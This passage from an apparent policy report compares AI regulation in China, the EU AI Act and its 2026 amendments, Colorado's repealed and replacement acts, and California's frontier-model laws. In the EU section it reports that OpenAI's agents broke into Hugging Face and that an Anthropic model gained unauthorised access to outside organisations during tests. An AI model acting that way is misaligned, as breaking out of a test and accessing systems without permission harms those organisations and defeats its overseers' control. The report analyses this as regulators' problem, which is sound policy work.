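The general AI law then returned to the government's agenda. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May that the cabinet's plan for the year called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system of risk control (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). On 3 November a planning-agency official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up work on a "basic" and comprehensive law, along with safety standards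 for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still has no national AI statute.

Officials have announced such a law before, so the promise is weak evidence that one is close. The phrase "whole life cycle" is new in this context and could matter, because the registry applies only when a company is ready to serve the public. The new standards could apply while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

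### Adaptive regulation or content control

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University argue that China benefits from writing targeted rules first, because they fit particular problems better than a general law and experience with them can inform a national law later. They would like to move algorithm registration into higher-level legislation to give it more authority.

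China's generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The CAC could move this quickly because it already had a filing system, provincial offices and companies that were used to dealing with them. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders called futile but officials gradually made effective.

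Sheehan and Du point out that outsiders can use model cards to look for bias, while the Chinese registry leaves the government to decide what counts as a security risk. The standard partly supports this criticism. Its keyword list and refusal questions need to cover only the 17 risks concerning political and social content and discrimination. None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking, biological weapons or a model that escapes human control, although a catch-all for other illegal content might cover some of this. The same standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, discusses such dangers but is not binding.

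The system still covers more than content control. Its rules on consent, copyright and couriers' working conditions have little to do with censorship, and the setting that stops a company from training on a user's conversations must be no more than about four clicks away. Zhang has instead criticised China for being lenient towards its AI companies in practice, arguing that this helps them compete but could leave regulators too far behind to prevent a serious accident.

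Bit Wise suggests that the filing process could become a strong tool for governing the risks of future frontier models, because officials already get access before launch. They could add questions about weapons or hacking without creating a new institution, but they would need people able to judge the answers. When ByteDance's staff explained their algorithms to the CAC in the registry's early days, they reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language.

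## The European Union's AI Act, rewritten while foundation models arrived

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, tried to cover all AI products in one law, whereas China wrote separate rules for each new kind. The Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what they were for and did not mention models that have no particular purpose. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the law. They added rules for the models themselves, and in 2026 they postponed most of the original rules.

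### Four levels of risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal borrowed its method from product-safety law and treated AI much like a toy or a lift. The company that makes such a product decides what it is for, checks it against technical standards, and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale anywhere in the EU.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring by governments; most live face recognition by police in public | Ban |
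| High risk | Sorting job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit, safety parts of medical devices | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | None |

The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Their developers would have to manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

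A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose, which the act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The definition has not changed since 2021 and appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act. Under this rule, a company selling a face matcher can work out its duties before the first sale, but the rule relies on the company's own description of the product.

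### A chatbot that sorts job applicants

Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling a chat assistant for answering questions and drafting text would mainly have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. A recruiter could still paste 50 résumés into the assistant and ask for the best five. The proposal's high-risk list included sorting applicants, but it covered only systems intended for that use, and the company had not intended it.

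The recruiter's employer might also have escaped the rules. A company that changed a system's purpose became its provider only if the system was already high-risk, and the assistant was not. The rules would have covered a firm that sold the assistant under its own name as a hiring tool, but a firm that only used it for hiring could argue that nobody had put a high-risk system on the market.

If that argument had failed, the employer would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen and document a model it had not designed.

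### Three years of repairs

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the law until someone gave them a regulated purpose. Whoever did so would carry all the duties. This closed the gap in the recruiter's case but, like New York's hiring law, gave the work to the organisation that knew least about the software.

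The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Under it, developers of general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would write later. They could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith.

This drew criticism from two directions. The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that a developer cannot assess every use its model might have, and that the law should focus on actual high-risk applications. That April, the AI Now Institute published a brief, with more than 50 signatories including Gebru, that called for duties on the original developers and warned that they could otherwise escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

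Parliament voted for its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. That version gave "foundation models" their own article, which applied regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, test the model, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

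That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, and proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict model rules. After three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept binding rules for all general-purpose models, as Parliament wanted, with light duties for most and heavier ones for the most capable.

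The table shows how each text would have treated the assistant in the hiring example.

| Text | Assistant's developer | Recruiter's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Tell people it is a machine | Unclear |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | No duties for a general-purpose system as such | Becomes the provider |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, unless it excludes such uses | Becomes the provider |
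| Parliament, June 2023 | Duties for its foundation model | Becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system |
| Final law, 2024 | Duties for its model, and more if the model is very capable | Becomes the provider |

Officials were still changing the text after the deal. According to LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, European companies had heard throughout the talks that the model rules would apply only to firms such as OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind. A provision from the last technical meetings extended the rules to anyone who alters a model, with obligations proportional to the change.

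### Duties on uses and duties on models

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages over three years, starting with the bans in February 2025. The bans cover the practices listed in the 2021 proposal, as well as predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, and scraping photographs from the web to build face databases, as Clearview did. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

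The Act's rules for high-risk systems keep the 2021 design. Vendors of hiring software have most of the duties, and for most listed uses vendors certify their own compliance. Employers must follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep logs, and tell applicants about the system. New York's law is nearly the reverse, since it gives vendors no duties. A listed system is exempt if it does only a narrow preparatory task, but never if it profiles people, as software that ranks applicants almost certainly does.

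The model rules apply regardless of purpose. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- document the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers that release their models under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts models that were trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text, speech, images or video.

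Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, on the Commission's help site for the act, presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

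This compute threshold is a tenth of the one that California and New York later chose, and it creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. It estimated that training a model at this scale cost tens of millions and said a handful of companies made them. But Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025.

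### When a deployer becomes the provider

The final law closed the gap in the hiring example. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), anyone who changes the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk now counts as its provider. The recruiter's employer would take on the same duties as a company that builds hiring software, including technical documentation, a compliance assessment and registration. Few employers could do this for a chat assistant, so in practice they would have to buy a dedicated product or avoid using the assistant to evaluate applicants.

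An employer that turns a developer's AI system into a high-risk one needs the developer's help to comply with the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, the developer must provide technical documentation, warn of known limitations and give access for testing, and it can be fined for refusing. But it does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This partly restores the Council's 2022 exemption, because a sentence in the terms of service can free a developer from helping the customer, though no longer from the model rules. OpenAI's policy forbids automating high-stakes employment decisions only where no human reviews them, and it is not obvious that such a conditional ban is enough to free OpenAI from helping.

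*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the purpose and risk level of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. For example, an agent that manages a company's email might sort job applications without anyone having decided that it should.

Changing a model is a separate matter from changing its purpose. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the act did not settle when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company would have to use more than 10²⁵ of its own to become the provider. Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's documents uses far less, so the late provision that alarmed European companies now affects very few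 of them.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for foundation model providers are short and general. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, with comments from about a thousand participants. The code came out on 10 July 2025, some ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other providers have to show it some other way.

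The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to every signatory that makes a general-purpose model, while the one on safety and security applies only to models above the systemic-risk threshold. In outline, the safety chapter requires the developer to write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. For each model, the developer must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its framework, and sends the AI Office a report before release.

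Signatories also agree to report a serious incident within two days if it causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and ten if it involves a death.

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. No Chinese developer had signed, although Chinese models are among the most widely downloaded.

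### The 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. The table combines dates from the regulation with a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
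| Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

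The delay may last longer for older software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Canada's directive has a similar exemption, which was one reason departments published so few assessments. A hiring tool built on a foundation model may lose the exemption sooner than an old scoring formula, because its vendor will probably want to replace the model.

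The new bans were Parliament's idea, not part of the Commission's proposal, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Around the turn of 2026, users of X had prompted its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs. A ban based only on intended purpose would have covered "nudifier" apps but not Grok, which has many purposes.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore prohibits selling a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also prohibits selling a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

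This second situation departs most clearly from the act's 2021 logic, because a developer can now break a ban on a use that it never intended and even forbade. This approach also suits a general model better than San Francisco's ban would, because an inspector can prompt the product and check the output.

The amendments also let developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias. A lack of such data undermined many of New York's audits. The amendments split supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that another company built on OpenAI's model.

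### Missing standards or lobbying

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would tell a company how to measure it. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member states were also late in setting up their enforcement authorities.

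The other explanation is lobbying. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman ruled out a pause within days, but in November the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay.

The executives had wanted to pause the model rules too, and the American government had separately pressed the EU to drop the Code of Practice, but the model rules stayed on schedule. This suggests that pressure was not the only reason the duties on uses were delayed. The model rules were easier to start on time because the code already existed, a single office enforced them, and the heavier duties fell on a few large companies, most of which had signed the code. The duties on uses needed dozens of standards documents and authorities in 27 countries.

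Missing standards explain only part of the amendments. Legislators also moved AI in machinery out of the act's main requirements and into machinery law, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI. None of these changes gives standards bodies more time. Companies had complained about overlapping rules, and the changes gave them some of what they asked for.

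According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were available, with a final deadline even if it had not. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies certainty and make another quiet delay less likely, but the duties could again fall due before the standards exist. Legislators would then face the same request for a delay in 2027.

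On balance, the duties on uses were probably late because the standards were missing, and lobbying accounts for much of what legislators loosened when they changed the dates.

### Objections to both halves

Some critics thought the duties on uses were weak even before the delay. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that private standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. A standard can specify how to test a cable, but deciding how much unequal treatment of applicants is acceptable is a political question. In November 2025, 127 civil-society groups called the wider package of digital changes, which also covered data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Industry critics thought the duties were too heavy, because a maker of medical devices would have to prove the same thing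 under two laws.

The model rules are also disputed. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that training computation is a poor guide to risk, because better algorithms and data let smaller models match older large ones. Some techniques also make a model more capable after training by having it spend more computation on each answer. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, had argued earlier that year that training computation is useful as a first filter, since a company can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can partly check it. The act uses it in roughly that way and lets the Commission designate models the filter misses.

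Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology companies had better access to the code's drafters than other participants did. The code also leaves discrimination out of the four risks that developers must consider, so they need to consider it only among other possible risks. A model's bias against some job applicants is therefore scrutinised mainly under the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply.

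The AI Office's capacity is also in question. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety, a figure Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave in reply to a question prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. These 40 people oversee companies that release new models every few weeks.

### The Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic

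Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first test of these powers concerns that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

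Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

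On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

The companies have a possible defence, because both incidents happened during tests. The act exempts any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act's definition of general-purpose models also excludes models at that stage. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on the incidents. The code would not help the Commission much either, since it only explains how to comply with the act.

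People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The act gives this view some support, because its preamble calls for developers to manage systemic risks over a model's whole life cycle and the exemption ends once a model is on the market. Much may therefore depend on which model each company was testing and when it was released.

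The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to check that it meets the requirements. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test does not fit that definition, even if it reaches real servers such as Hugging Face's. The legislators who wrote the exemption wanted to spare developers paperwork before they had a product, and they expected harm to come from products.

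## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

Among American states, Colorado came closest to copying Europe's rules on high-risk uses of AI. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act on 17 May 2024, eleven weeks before the EU's entered into force. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) described Colorado's rules as the most far-reaching in the nation. Both the EU and Colorado later postponed their high-risk duties, and in 2026 Colorado's legislators voted to replace theirs before anyone had enforced them.

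### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, work, a financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service.

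An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. This definition covered much more than New York's hiring law, since it included scores that carried less weight than an interview.

The act required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Since the definition covered impact, a company could be responsible for a pattern it had not intended. But the impact had to be unlawful, so the act mostly added a duty to look for discrimination that other laws already prohibited. The definition excluded a company's own bias testing and any use solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or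 redress past discrimination.

The act would have required developers to give deployers documents on a system's uses, training data and limitations, and on how they had tested it for discrimination. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

The act required more of deployers than of developers. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme that took account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework for AI, and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They had to keep these assessments on file for the attorney general but, unlike Canada's departments, did not have to publish them. They also had to notify people before a decision and, after a refusal, give the reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

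A company that met all the specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### Chat assistants and adapted models

The 2024 act imposed no separate duties for general-purpose models, although ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) still mentioned general-purpose AI in a definition of synthetic content, but the final text does not use the term "general-purpose AI".

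The act listed chat assistants, along with calculators and spam filters, among technologies that did not count as high-risk. To qualify, an assistant needed a usage policy that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption ended once the tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Without that role, a system was not high-risk anyway, so the exemption had no practical effect.

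The act treated anyone who deliberately changed a system as a developer if the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The European Commission's guidelines on modified models instead use a test based on how much computation a company used. Under Colorado's act, a property company could have become a developer by fine-tuning a model on its past choices of tenant, or arguably just by writing a prompt, since the act set no minimum size for a change.

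### Two years of second thoughts

Legislators introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, less than a month before their session ended. The House passed it by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto it, arguing that nobody had studied where existing law fell short.

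Polis signed the act "with reservations". He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. A week later, AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), a joint business letter, complained that legislators had not addressed most of the industry's concerns. In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, jointly promised to revise the law.

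In a special session in August 2025, legislators considered a bill that would have repealed most of the act, but agreed only to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. That month Weiser, who would have to enforce the act, called it "really problematic". In October Polis convened a working group, and in December a White House executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's. On 17 March 2026 the working group proposed removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

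### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the act would force the company to change Grok's answers on subjects such as race, regulated business outside Colorado, and was too vague to follow. xAI also objected that the act treated discrimination as acceptable when its aim was diversity.

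According to xAI, Grok was a high-risk system because some customers use it to screen résumés or process mortgage applications. On that reading, a developer could fall under the act because of how customers used its product. However, the developer's duty of care covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", so xAI may have overstated its obligations. It had a reason to do so, since a company must usually show that a law affects it before it can challenge that law.

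The federal government joined the case on 24 April. The head of the Justice Department's civil rights division called this the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, Fox News reported. The Justice Department (2026) objected both to the diversity exemption and to any requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparities. The administration had already taken the same position on lending.

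The exemption allowed companies to widen their applicant pools but did not require it, which weakens the claim that Colorado was imposing an ideology. The department's argument is more persuasive when it says that a company held responsible for unequal results will adjust its system by race to avoid them. No court has ruled on either point.

The parties agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same session, over conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and it had not done so by mid-November. The replacement may therefore take effect while nobody can enforce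 it.

### From the system to the decision

Polis signed the replacement, which had broad support from both parties, on 14 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old act only from 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties still began on 30 June. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce them that summer.

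The new act applies to "automated decision-making technology" used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The list of consequential decisions is similar to the old act's but omits legal services.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
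| Risk programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after major changes | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documents | Uses, data, limits and bias testing | Uses, data, limits and notice of important updates |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
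| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons, the system's contribution, data used | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; more on request |
| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
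| Small firms | Partly exempt below 50 employees | No exemption |

The older act also depended on decisions, since they determined whether a system was high-risk. But its largest duties concerned the system as a whole, and it required deployers to assess the system even if nobody complained. Under the new act, most of a deployer's work begins when a decision goes against someone.

A rejected applicant can now correct a wrong income figure or ask a person to look again. The act does not require anyone to compare results between groups, so a tool could consistently rank one group lower without the applicant or the company noticing. New York's law at least requires that comparison.

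Existing discrimination law still applies. In discrimination cases, the new act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, though a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to. The act also voids contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party, so a vendor like Workday could not make Colorado employers pay for its share of the fault. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says this change calls for immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

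The new act mentions foundation models only in its exceptions for spreadsheets, which do not cover spreadsheets that use them. It also requires developers to tell deployers about any update likely to affect results, including a change to the model's parameters or default settings. This rule suits foundation models better than New York's yearly audit does.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They exempt most small businesses and apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they generally require a business to let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, while Colorado has no opt-out.

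### A landlord and a chat assistant

Suppose a landlord in Denver with twelve flats and no employees receives 30 applications for one flat. She pastes the applications into a chat assistant, asks it to rank them and offers the flat to the top-ranked applicant.

Under the 2024 act, the assistant's ranking of applicants would have been a substantial factor in a housing decision, so the assistant would have been a high-risk system and the landlord its deployer. Her small size would probably not have exempted her from the risk programme and impact assessment, because the exemption required her to use the system for a purpose its developer had disclosed, and xAI's consumer terms, for example, forbid high-stakes automated decisions about housing. She would have had to assess a model she knew almost nothing about, although the act asked only for information reasonably available to her. She would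 also have had to notify all 30 applicants and give the 29 she refused an explanation and a chance to appeal.

Under the 2026 act, she may owe them nothing. The act excludes assistants that answer questions or generate content for consumers if no one has marketed, configured or intended the tool for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output in them. The first condition covers tools not "intended by a person" for such use, and it is unclear whether the landlord counts as that person. If only the seller's intention matters, a developer can take its assistant outside the act by adding a sentence to its terms that prohibits such use, much as European developers can avoid having to help their customers comply.

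If her own intention counts, the act covers her. She must post a notice, explain the assistant's role to the 29 rejected applicants within 30 days, and keep records for three years. If an applicant asks for a review and one is commercially reasonable, a trained person, probably her, must do it without simply accepting the ranking. She does not have to write a risk programme or check whether the ranking disadvantaged anyone because of race.

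The type of account could also matter. xAI's business terms do not expressly prohibit high-stakes automated decisions, so a landlord using the business version of Grok would find it harder to claim the exclusion. If she asked Grok only to summarize the applications, another exclusion might apply.

### Why the first act failed

Opponents objected to the act's cost and vague duties, and there is evidence that the duties were vague. Deployers would have had to decide which risks were "reasonably foreseeable" in software they had not built. The attorney general's rules could have helped, but they were still not final nine weeks before the act was due to take effect.

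Industry pressure is the obvious alternative explanation. Business groups had asked for a veto, and two years later they got a law without the most expensive duties. But xAI's lawsuit cannot have first persuaded officials to drop the anti-discrimination duty, because the working group had proposed dropping it three weeks earlier. Polis and Weiser had doubts almost from the start, and Rodriguez sponsored both acts. Lobbying probably explains how much legislators removed better than why they changed the law, since they could have clarified "reasonable care" and still kept the impact assessment.

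Neither explanation depends on foundation models. A landlord who bought an old-fashioned tenant-scoring formula would have faced the same vague duties and many of the same costs. Foundation models did make it harder to divide the duties between developers and landlords, because the developer of a general assistant may not know that anyone uses it to choose tenants.

The dispute is now over the attorney general's rules, which he must adopt by 1 January 2027. He published a draft in October and said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the attorney general. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply and a narrower presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision.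 Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups also objected to the short timetable. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the act, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees.

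## California's and New York's laws on frontier developers

Colorado's legislators never found a workable way to divide duties between a landlord and the company behind her chat assistant. California's and New York's laws cover only the companies that train the largest models, often called frontier models. They address disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make, and set no rules for hiring, lending or housing.

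### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to set up protections against its theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

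California's vetoed AI safety bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models, according to the digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year.

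The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to IRIS Merlin. Eight of California's members of Congress had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the size test, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a law about the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought the bill ignored context, because it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (quoted in The Hill), whether or not anyone used the system for important decisions.

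The argument about context works well for a hiring tool and is close to the reasoning behind Colorado's first act. It works less well for the dangers SB 1047 addressed. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen can do so in an ordinary chat window, and if a model escapes from a test, nobody has chosen the setting it ends up in. The argument about size is stronger, but a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold.

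### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own safety measures and the government checks their claims. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow this advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

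*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait leave the public exposed. SB 53 is therefore partly a way to collect evidence for later laws. Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives SB 53's incident reports.

The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would qualify, with 1.1 × 10²⁶. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A developer counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million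 in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

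Large developers must also:

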